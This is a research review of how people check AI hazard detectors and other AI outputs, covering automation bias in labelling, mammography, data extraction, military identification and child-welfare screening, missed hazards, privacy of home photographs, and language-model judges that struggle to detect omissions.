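Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far a model's suggestions can shift human labels. They asked 410 people to identify themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, in quotations from community discussions. Five people labelled each quotation and a majority decided. GPT-4's labels scored an F1 of 0.47 against the majority's when people worked without seeing them, and 0.79 when other people saw them first. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the score rose only because the human labels changed.

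Some of those people may have been right to follow the suggestions, since themes are open to interpretation and readers can notice something in a suggestion that they had overlooked. Whether a curb ramp is missing is less open to interpretation, so the effect could well be smaller for physical hazards. But if a developer scores a detector against labels that people made by reviewing its output, a higher score could mean either that the detector improved or that the reviewers agreed with it more readily, and the developer can't tell which.

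Video annotators edited more actively in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025). They accepted 24% of the model's suggested segments unchanged, revised the rest and deleted none. A revised segment can still carry the model's influence when the annotator moves its edges without asking whether the segment should be there.

One remedy is to have people answer before they see the model's output, as the annotators for *WhoSaidIt* did. It takes longer, so a project might do it only for test pictures and a sample of the training ones. That sample can also reveal how strongly suggestions sway people. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a correction for this, which in simplified form is

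*B* = (*A* − δ) / (1 − δ)

where *A* is the share of people who accepted the label they were shown, δ is their estimated tendency to accept labels regardless, and *B* is the corrected level of support. If 60% accept a "loose rug" label and δ is 0.2, the corrected support is 50%, which is a reason to look again before training on it.

### Careless and malicious corrections

Asking for more detail can produce fewer corrections. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked values an AI system had extracted from tables of emissions data. Some only had to mark the wrong values, while others also had to supply the right ones. The second group left more errors uncorrected, but also changed fewer correct values. If a home app asks why a resident deleted a warning, the resident should therefore be able to answer with a single tap.

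Other people may send false corrections on purpose. A landlord might delete every warning about a building's entrance before a prospective tenant sees the report, and if the system retrains on deletions, the false examples could affect its results for other buildings too. CompliVision, RampNet and Sidewalk Stewards did not test for sabotage. The risk is worth taking seriously because 20 good corrections changed the model a lot in Boston, and 20 bad ones could presumably change it as much.

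A developer can take simple precautions, such as limiting how many examples any one account contributes and requiring a second person to confirm the deletion of a serious hazard. Duan and colleagues suggested giving more weight to contributors with a good record. That helps against careless contributors, but a patient saboteur could build up a good record first.

Ng and colleagues use a different check for written feedback. Before their system adds a reviewer's explanation to its permanent instructions, it tests the new instructions on earlier examples and discards the explanation if the results become unstable. This check would stop a prank such as "ladders are always safe". It could also block a correct explanation that exposes a mistake in the earlier examples, so a person should review what the system discards.

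### Testing before release

A retrained model can improve on average but get worse at detecting important hazards. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* describes how updates meant to improve a model can introduce new errors that an overall score conceals. Rare hazards are especially vulnerable to this. If residents send in 1,000 corrections about medicine bottles and three about missing smoke alarms, a model trained only on the corrections may get worse at detecting missing smoke alarms with little effect on its overall score. Training on old and new examples together reduces this loss of accuracy. Ng and colleagues also limited how much their model could change by adjusting only 0.3% of its parameters.

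A developer can detect forgetting only with enough test examples of each serious hazard. If a new model finds all five missing smoke alarms in a test set, its true recall could still be as low as 55%. If it finds all 30 in a larger set, the developer can be about 95% confident that its recall is above 90%. Some hazards may be too rare to learn at all from the available pictures. Liu and colleagues' models scored zero on steep curb ramps, even with cleaned data.

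The test pictures must not show the same objects as the training pictures. The average curb ramp in RampNet's data appears in 4.5 panoramas, so a random split would have tested the model on ramps that were also in its training pictures, photographed from another angle. O'Meara and colleagues kept panoramas within 60 metres of each other in the same set. For home scans, all photographs of a given home should be in the same set.

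A fixed test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a check on updates to clinical models, calls an update a "false improvement" if it looks better in validation but not on new data. If a developer tries 20 new versions that are no better than the old one, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who retrains every month will reach 20 attempts in under two years. Random audits can supply new test pictures, which is another reason to continue them even though they find few hazards.

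*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) points out that an update that helps people in general is little comfort to someone whose own photographs get worse results. A resident who has learned that an app is reliable about rugs may have stopped checking for them, and would be caught off guard if an update started missing them.

### Photographs of people's homes

Project Sidewalk uses photographs of public streets, but a home detector needs pictures of bedrooms and bathrooms. If developers can't collect those pictures, they can't retrain the detector on them or learn which predictions were wrong. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* treats this as normal for private photo collections and explores ways to update predictions without feedback.

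A resident might agree to send only the part of the picture that contains the disputed object. That leaves out the rest of the room, but a close-up of a medicine bottle may still show a name and a prescription. Cropping also removes information that the model needs. Duan and colleagues found that fixed-size crops often cut features off, and that some judgements depend on the surroundings, such as whether an object blocks the path. A grab bar warning is also hard to judge from a picture of the bar alone, which doesn't show how far it is from the toilet.

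Consent to a scan shouldn't count as consent to training, since a resident can benefit from the scan without contributing to training. If a resident later withdraws consent, deleting the photograph from the server doesn't remove what a released model has already learned from it, so the developer would have to retrain the model without it. Dated versions of the training set make this possible, because the developer can use them to identify which models were trained on the photograph.

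## Do reviewers reject the machine's false alarms or accept them?

The earlier worked example used an assumed figure of 80% for the share of the detector's false flags that the reviewer rejected. Su and colleagues didn't measure how many false warnings residents deleted, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of review, by radiologists, online workers, military cadets and the staff of a child-welfare hotline. In each case the reviewers were shown the machine's wrong flag, rating or score. Some groups accepted most of these mistakes, while others rejected most.

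### Planting mistakes

To find out whether people accept a machine's mistakes, researchers have to know which outputs are mistakes. They usually take cases with known answers, attach wrong suggestions to some and right ones to the rest, and don't tell participants which are which.

Counting how often people make mistakes after a false alarm overstates the machine's influence, because some would have made the same mistakes unaided. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. The AI's false flags included harmless variations in artery shape, much as RASSAR's included bottles that looked like medicine. The three readers at each level of experience together gave 30 ratings of falsely flagged scans.

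| Readers | Rated suspicious without AI | Rated suspicious with the AI's false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 12 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 11 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

"Suspicious" here means any rating other than "unremarkable". The inexperienced readers were suspicious in 23 of the 30 readings with the AI's false flags and in 11 without them, so the flags added about 12. The very experienced readers were no more suspicious with the flags than without them. With only three people in each group, one unusually trusting reader could account for much of the difference between the groups.

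Another method is to have people answer first, then show them the suggestion and let them change their minds. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, used it to test AI agents, but their measure would work equally well for people:

commission-error rate = P(final answer wrong | first answer right, suggestion wrong)

This counts only people who had the right answer and gave it up, so it matches the narrower definition of a commission error. It may understate how often people accept wrong flags in ordinary review, where they see the flag before forming an opinion.

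### Wrong ratings on mammograms

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine comes from a 2023 laboratory study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

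| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored lower because they overruled about a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected only about a fifth of the wrong ones. Even the very experienced group scored only slightly above 70%.

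A wrong suggestion could be too high or too low, and the closest equivalent of a false alarm is one that is too high. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, averaging 4.0 on the team's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% shows that the AI's suggestion made a very large difference to inexperienced radiologists' accuracy, but not how much of that difference was harm from wrong suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the team did not test the radiologists without AI. If they would have rated 60% correctly on their own, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

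The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists trust the system more than they would trust a real product. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram is part of an experiment has less reason to question the machine's suggestions than one whose patient is waiting for a result.

### Later reading studies

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied how readers responded to real mistakes made by a commercial product, Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. Lunit had marked something suspicious in 14 cases without cancer. The share of these that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it.

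Oddly, a false alarm may make readers less alarmed because of the score the software gives each mark. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the software displays any mark that scores 10 or more. A low score may have reassured a reader who was already worried about that spot. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, a normal mammogram on which the AI placed two marks scoring 35 on the left breast and one scoring 10 on the right. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, but only two did with it.

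The improvement could have less flattering explanations. The same readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed, so they may have become less willing to call anything suspicious. They also read the cases without AI first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Even with the AI, they failed to clear about six in ten of the falsely marked cases. Taib's team nevertheless concluded that readers may dismiss false alarms, and advised vendors to concentrate on reducing misses. Rejecting false alarms takes time, though. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

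Subtler mistakes may be harder for reviewers to reject. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment that secretly moved 30% of an AI's ratings by one category, a change small enough to seem plausible. Radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own decision in one phase and after it in another. The same outlet's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a Milan study, apparently the same one, followed the altered advice in about a third of cases.

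An AI assistant that is usually right can improve radiologists' average accuracy while still misleading them on the cases it gets wrong. A test set in which a third or half of the suggestions are wrong will make any assistant look dangerous. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and were more accurate on average with an approved AI product than without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, mentions another study from July 2026 in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

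### The annotation experiment

The *International AI Safety Report* cites a much larger experiment, with 2,784 participants, as evidence that people correct fewer mistakes when correction takes more effort or when they view AI favourably. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) have since published this experiment, the emissions-table study *Bias in the Loop*, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. The experiment's details make the finding about effort look weaker than the report's summary suggests.

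Each participant checked ten values that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the values themselves, imitating the kinds of mistakes language models make. They scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong and three right.

Participants randomly assigned to type in corrections missed more mistakes but rejected fewer right values. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people accept more values, both right and wrong, without making them worse at telling the two apart. Beck's team calls the effect on corrections a weak tendency.

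The small gain in accuracy may come from the choice of tables. One correct value, from BlackBerry's report, looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. Anything that discourages people from flagging values will raise accuracy on a table like that. With a different set of tables, the typing requirement could have lowered accuracy.

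The type of mistake mattered far more than the typing.

| Mistake in the AI's value | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number, but for another year or category | about 77% |
| Value that broke the written rules for what counts | 31% |

Anyone could catch the first two by comparing the value with the table. To catch the third, people had to understand the rules, which appeared in a tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. A home report can contain both kinds of mistake. A resident can see that a "medicine" bottle contains soy sauce, but may not realise that the app has applied a wheelchair rule to a counter that no wheelchair user will use.

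A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Their attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more mistakes but also rejected more correct values. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways that make them better checkers. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, so they may be poor judges of their own systems' output.

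A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, though it was only £0.75. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no meaningful difference. This gives some reason to doubt that the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment explain its results. However, ten correct suggestions may build more trust than three, and radiologists may form impressions differently from online workers.

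The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can show which conditions made people accept more of the AI's mistakes, but not how many mistakes they would have made alone.

### Cadets and the public

People might learn to resist a machine's mistakes. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

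Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Sometimes they received no advice. Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
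|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong AI advice, adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The first row understates how often both groups followed it, because it includes trials in which the advice was right. The second row is closer to what a designer needs to know.

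The third row appears to show that both groups refused good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and Kahn's team interprets it that way. But the figure probably includes many people who were right to begin with and so had no reason to switch. If the researchers had counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, there should be far fewer than the 516 they report for cadets. AI advice was part of four of the nine conditions, so the total number of easy trials with AI advice should be about

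236 cadets × 5 easy trials × 4/9 ≈ 524.

That is almost exactly the number in the paper. A cadet who correctly identified a plane and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having refused correct advice. The true refusal rate could be much lower, and it may differ between the groups even though these figures don't.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets may have made fewer commission errors because of their military education and exposure to AI. Another possible reason is that many members of the public were probably guessing, and it's reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice. In the untimed practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of the planes correctly, close to the 50% expected by chance, while the cadets identified 77%. The cadets still did better after the team adjusted for practice scores. But they also took part three years later than the public,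 earned a small course credit for it and expected to make such decisions in their careers, so the study can't isolate the effect of training.

The cadets' attitudes complicate the finding that people who like AI make worse reviewers. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but much less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people. They changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% vs. 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. Reviewers may be able to like a detector and still check it if they have a realistic idea of how often it's wrong.

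### Call workers who overruled the score

The strongest evidence that people can resist a machine's mistakes comes from real decisions. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave workers on its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each report of possible maltreatment from 1 to 20. The worker reads the score, considers what the caller said and decides whether to send someone to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child will later be removed from home scores 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

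The county later discovered that a software fault had been feeding the tool wrong data, such as zeros where the records showed a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Other researchers have to show people wrong scores deliberately, but here trained staff saw them while handling real families' cases, and nobody thought they were in an experiment.

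The workers used the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases. But they did not follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of all the cases the tool displayed as mandatory, and 57% of those it displayed as mandatory by mistake.

The workers overruled 43% of the false "mandatory" flags, even though each refusal required a supervisor's approval. This shows that they were willing to disagree with an official system, but it is weaker evidence that they could tell false flags from true ones, because they overruled about a third of all mandatory flags. Workers who ignored a third of the flags at random would also have stopped many false alarms, but they would have ignored about a third of the true flags too.

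Workers were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. When investigators visited, they opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the workers had evidently noticed a real difference. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a similarly clear pattern only at the top of the scale. The study is therefore stronger evidence for human review in general than for the idea that people reject false alarms.

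The comparison has two other limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so many of the mistakes hardly mattered. And a "correct" score is the one the tool would have displayed with correct data. A worker who declined a case with a correct score of 19 may have had a good reason that the tool didn't take into account, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

### What made the difference

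The four main studies differ in what people could check, how they registered disagreement and how the researchers counted mistakes, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | What people could check the machine against | How they disagreed | Response to the machine's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | The same mammogram | Chose another rating | 54% to 80% of ratings wrong |
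| Beck and colleagues | The source table and written rules | Flagged the value, and in half of cases typed a new one | 18% to 69% accepted, depending on the mistake |
| Kahn and colleagues | The picture and a guide to wing and tail shapes | Kept their first answer | 8% (cadets) and 18% (public) switched |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The caller's account and the county's records | Declined the case, with a supervisor's approval | 57% of false "mandatory" flags followed |

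Even so, they suggest that the 80% rejection rate in the worked example was optimistic. If the reviewer rejected 43% of the false flags, as the call workers did, and still kept 90% of the true ones, the list's precision would be 37% instead of 62%. If the reviewer rejected two-thirds of the false flags, about the average for the four mistakes in the emissions tables, precision would be 50%.

**Independent information** probably helped the call workers most. The fault corrupted the tool's copy of a family's history, but the workers could still open the original records and had heard the caller. A radiologist has only the image that the AI has already judged. People who screen job applicants may have even less to go on. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates without AI advice, but favored whichever group the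 AI preferred when they had its advice. When the bias was severe, their choices matched the AI's picks around 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Each recommendation may look reasonable in such a case, because the bias shows up only across many of them.

Residents are in a good position by this standard because they can pick up the bottle and read the label. A Project Sidewalk volunteer judging a cropped street photograph is more like the radiologist, because the volunteer has no second view of the kerb unless the software provides one.

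**Expertise** reduced the influence of false flags in both medical experiments that compared levels of experience, but did not remove it in the mammography study. The expertise also has to be relevant to the hazard. Someone who has lived in a house for thirty years knows what every object in it is, but not necessarily how far a grab bar should be from a toilet. De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that workers who start with a score on the screen may never learn to judge a case without it as well as the call workers they studied, who had learned the job before the tool existed. The same could happen to home inspectors who train with a detector.

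More time helps only if people spend it checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on machines. But people checking emissions tables spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on right ones, so they generally didn't check wrong values more closely. Those who spent longer on the whole task caught more mistakes, once the researchers adjusted for other differences, but also rejected more values that were right.

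The evidence on **accountability** is thinner, and none of the four studies varied it. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. The call workers were clearly accountable, since a wrong decision could leave a child in danger or send an investigator to a blameless family. The online workers could lose only a small bonus, and offering it changed nothing.

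The **effort needed to disagree** with the AI differed between studies. Kahn's participants had already given an answer, so they could reject the AI's advice by leaving that answer alone, but had to act to accept it. This may be one reason so few accepted wrong advice. The same may have happened in the LabelAId trial, where volunteers had already placed their labels. In the emissions task, accepting a value took a click, while replacing it sometimes required searching through a table.

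The county's workers also had a reason to question the tool's flags, because accepting a false one used up a visit that another child might have needed. The county could not investigate every family, and its overall investigation rate stayed at about 45% after it introduced the tool. By contrast, a radiologist in an experiment loses nothing by agreeing with a rating that is too high.

Some of this deference may not be specific to machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues summarise, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether the label attributed it to an AI or a human expert. If people defer to advice in general, a notice that a warning "was generated by AI" won't do much to make residents check it.

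In a home-scanning app, these conditions favor rejecting some false warnings and accepting others. A resident can reject a false medicine warning with a glance and a tap, and has a reason to do so, since accepting it means moving the soy sauce. To reject a false warning about a table's height, the resident has to find a tape measure and know which height the rule allows, while leaving the warning in the report takes no effort that day. A developer could measure how many false warnings of each kind residents catch by planting a few in a test scan.

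## Do reviewers notice hazards that the machine missed?

A false medicine warning names an object and shows where it is, so the resident can walk over and read the label. But if the app misses a counter that is too high, the resident would have to search the kitchen without a prompt and know that counter height can be a problem.

The earlier formula for recall after review, *k* × *r*, assumed that the reviewer checks only the flags. If the reviewer also searches everything else and finds a share *u* of the hazards that the detector missed, then

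recall = *rk* + (1 − *r*)*u*.

In the worked example, *r* and *k* are both 90%, so recall is 81% if the reviewer doesn't search and 91% if the reviewer finds everything the detector missed. As with false alarms, researchers can measure the detector's influence only by comparing how well people perform with and without its marks.

### How a mark can end a search

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) asked 163 people to look for a tilted letter T among tilted Ls, behind grainy noise that imitated breast tissue on a mammogram. Each picture had 12 letters, and a third of the pictures contained a T. One group saw plain pictures. Two other groups saw a red circle around one letter in many of the pictures, as detection software might mark a suspicious spot. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for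 the other. The team didn't tell either group how reliable the circles were.

| | Circles usually right | Circles usually wrong | No circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| T found when the circle was on it | 89% | 84% | – |
| T found when the circle was on another letter | 42% | 62% | – |
| T found overall | 78% | 67% | 63% |

The usually reliable circles helped on average, but when one was on the wrong letter, people found a third fewer Ts than people who had no circles. Misplaced circles did not measurably harm the group that saw them often.

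People shown reliable circles also stopped looking sooner. In pictures without a T, they took 3.3 seconds to answer correctly when there was a circle and 3.5 seconds when there wasn't, while the group without circles took 4.4 seconds. They seem to have searched less thoroughly in general, and slightly less thoroughly still when they saw a circle.

This was partly reasonable. Given the proportions in the design, the chance that a picture with a misplaced circle had a T elsewhere was 20% for the group with reliable circles and 43% for the group with unreliable ones. Someone who dismisses a wrong flag from a good detector has less reason to expect a hazard elsewhere, but if there is one, the detector has already missed it. A better detector could therefore make people worse at catching the hazards it still misses.

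Average scores can hide this cost. If *u* fell from 63% to 42% in the worked example, overall recall would fall only from 87% to 85%, but the share of the detector's misses that nobody catches would rise from 37% to 58%. Both values of *u* are probably too high for a real home, where hazards are much rarer than the Ts were. Kunar (2022) notes in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that people miss a high proportion of targets that seldom appear. In Kunar's experiments with mammograms, participants missed fewer cancers overall, without raising more false alarms, if they searched each picture before seeing the software's marks. This supports the idea that early marks interfere with the search.

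Older experiments found similar effects with simpler or simulated detectors. Moher and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which people looked at less of a picture when it had marks, and missed a target more often when a mark was on something else.

Correct marks may also lead reviewers to stop searching too soon. Researchers call it "satisfaction of search" when people stop after finding one target when another remains. *Satisfaction of search* reports evidence of this in people who looked for up to two faces camouflaged in forest and jungle scenes. A resident who confirms a correct rug warning in the bathroom might likewise leave without noticing that the toilet has no grab bar.

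### Knives in the wrong part of the bag

Trained professionals can also overlook hazards that the machine missed. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) had airport screeners search X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives, with up to 15 seconds for each bag. A simulated detector drew red frames around possible explosives. It framed 48 of the 64 bombs and also drew 32 wrong frames.

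The team analysed the results of 99 screeners in three groups, which differed only in where the wrong frames appeared. For one group, the wrong frames were all in harmless bags. For another, they were all in bags that had a gun or knife elsewhere in the picture. The third group saw an equal mix.

Screeners' detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower when some or all of the wrong frames were in bags with weapons. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was smaller. The researchers had warned everyone that a framed bag might have a gun or knife elsewhere, and the detector looked only for explosives, so the screeners had no reason to think it had checked for knives. The frame apparently interfered with their search anyway. A home app that marks rugs and medicine could similarly make people more likely to miss a hazard it wasn't designed to find, such as a frayed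 cable.

How this happens is less clear from the experiment. The group that saw only misplaced frames had them in 16 of the 32 bags with knives, and the mixed group had them in eight. If each frame affected only the bag it was in, the mixed group should have lost about half as much accuracy, but it did no better. Huegli's team suggests that people who saw only one kind of wrong frame learned to search the rest of the bag after dismissing the frame.

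Screeners were good at finding the bombs that the detector missed. The three groups found between 90% and 93% of all bombs. Even if the lowest-scoring group accepted every correct frame, it must have found at least 60% of the 16 unframed bombs:

(90% × 64 − 48) / 16 = 60%

These screeners had trained to recognise bombs, and 24% of the bags contained a prohibited item, so they had good reason to keep looking. At real checkpoints, only about 2% to 4% of bags do, including those with test images that airports insert to keep screeners alert. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to do more harm under those conditions.

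People also overlook things they aren't searching for when no machine is involved. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a test in which 24 radiologists looked for nodules in lung scans. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of them didn't notice it. The article suggests that AI could help by highlighting every anomaly it detects. This would help only with anomalies the AI recognises, and a detector trained just on nodules would probably miss the gorilla too.

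Recent evidence from breast screening is mixed. In a study by Taib and colleagues, readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI missed when they used the AI than when they read without it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* is more encouraging. In that study, a human reader gave a second opinion after a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion than if a person had. But this result combines missed cancers with false alarms. The AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did, so the second readers may have been correcting mainly those.

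### Omissions in a draft

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some of which contained planted mistakes. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

The physicians caught omissions at least as often as visible errors, which is unexpected if omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the screen points to them. This may be because physicians already know what a reply to a patient should include and can compare the draft with that. Few residents have such a clear idea of what a home safety report should contain. It is just as worrying that the physicians also missed most of the errors that were in front of them. A well-written draft may get little scrutiny of any kind.

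How many omissions people find also depends on whether they look for them. *One note in three* (2026) examined three commercial AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. Omissions made up 23% of the errors it verified. Fox and colleagues put the share at 54% to 86% in three earlier audits. The new study required stricter proof, and its panel upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. But the paper also notes that reading for what is missing is a different process from checking what is there, so the earlier reviewers may have found more omissions partly because they searched for them. A developer who counts a detector's misses by the hazards residents add has the same problem, because a short list could mean that the detector missed little or that residents hardly looked.

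### Checking without seeing

Some people who would benefit most from a hazard detector cannot check its results by eye. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) studied 12 blind and low-vision people in their own homes. Each participant photographed 15 packaged products, such as cans of soda and jars of herbs, with a phone app that spoke the product's name. They then said whether the name was right and how sure they were, and later repeated the task with the same products.

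The app was right about 76% of the time. Participants identified 49% of its errors on average, and they did no better in the second round (46%) than in the first (51%), although they decided faster. They said they were certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong name and 90% of the cases where they accepted a right one, so their confidence did little to show which names needed another check. Most participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify, though one said they wouldn't know if an app used in daily life was wrong.

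The participants had several ways to check a name, and each would work for some home hazards and fail for others.

| Way of checking | Example from the study | Where it could work at home | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, weight and texture | Broth moves in its container more than diced tomatoes do | A rug underfoot | A smoke alarm on the ceiling |
| Comparing repeated results | The app called two different cans "apricot" | An object that the app labels inconsistently | A counter that the app mislabels in every scan |
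| Asking another app or a sighted person | Participants did this with apps they already used | A printed medicine label | A hazard that nobody thinks to ask about |

Touch worked poorly for products with the same shape and weight, such as regular and diet cola. Repeated scans could also confuse people. One participant became less sure of everything after the app gave the same object different names.

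Participants had an easier task in one respect than someone looking for a missed hazard. They always had an object in their hands and a name for it that they could question, and the researchers had told them which 15 products to expect. A blind resident with an incomplete hazard report has none of these aids. The 49% figure is therefore probably too high as an estimate of the share of missed hazards such a resident would find, although residents know their own homes far better than participants knew the test products.

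The app's "Don't know" answers were more useful than its wrong ones. Participants responded to them by changing the photograph, most often by turning the object to show another side. A hazard detector could also report when it can't assess an object or a place. If it announced "I couldn't measure the kitchen counter", a resident who can't see the screen would know to check the counter, and could measure it with a tactile tape measure or ask someone for help.

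### Can a second AI search for misses?

Developers use language models as "judges" to check the output of other models, and a judge could in principle look for missed hazards as well as false alarms. Fox and colleagues tested this on medical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes from consultation transcripts. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single flaw, either a missing fact (298 pairs) or an added or altered fact (202 pairs). The judge read each note separately, alongside its transcript.

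Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note in each pair received the worse score 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, counting ties as half. For missing facts, the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Real use is harder because the judge sees only one note and has no second score for comparison. The version that did best in the paired test flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags are almost useless for finding omissions.

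The likely reason is that a model asked to find errors can point to a false statement, but an omission leaves no text to point to. Asking the judge about completeness, taking eight votes and having software rewrite the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector. Some of these changes made the judge flag more notes, but it also flagged more of the notes that had nothing missing.

Turning the search into a series of checks helped. One method has a model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and grade how serious it would be to omit each one. A model then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the method flags the note if any critical fact is absent. A cheaper method puts similar instructions into a single prompt and lets the model reason at greater length.

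| Method | Flagged, of notes with an omission | Flagged, of notes with a critical omission | Flagged, of complete notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge with an open question | 8.3% | – | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

Asking for a separate answer on each fact helped more than providing the list of facts. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, it ranked 63% of the omission pairs correctly, up from 57%. When the judge had to answer for each fact, it ranked 79% correctly.

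Even the best of these methods missed 63% of the notes with omissions. Flagging less serious omissions too would have caught 59% of them, but would have wrongly flagged 36% of the complete notes. The single prompt needed a new threshold when the team tried it on notes from commercial products. The results also depend on the model. One from another family did somewhat better with an open question, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 4% of complete ones. Newer models may improve on all these figures.

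A home detector could use the same approach with a list for each room. For a kitchen, a second model could check whether the photographs show a counter, whether the report includes its height, and whether there is a smoke alarm. It should also be able to return "can't tell", so that a poor photograph leads to another look instead of a guess. This might have exposed RASSAR's missing counter heights, because the list would prompt a check for the counter even if Apple's software had labelled it incorrectly.

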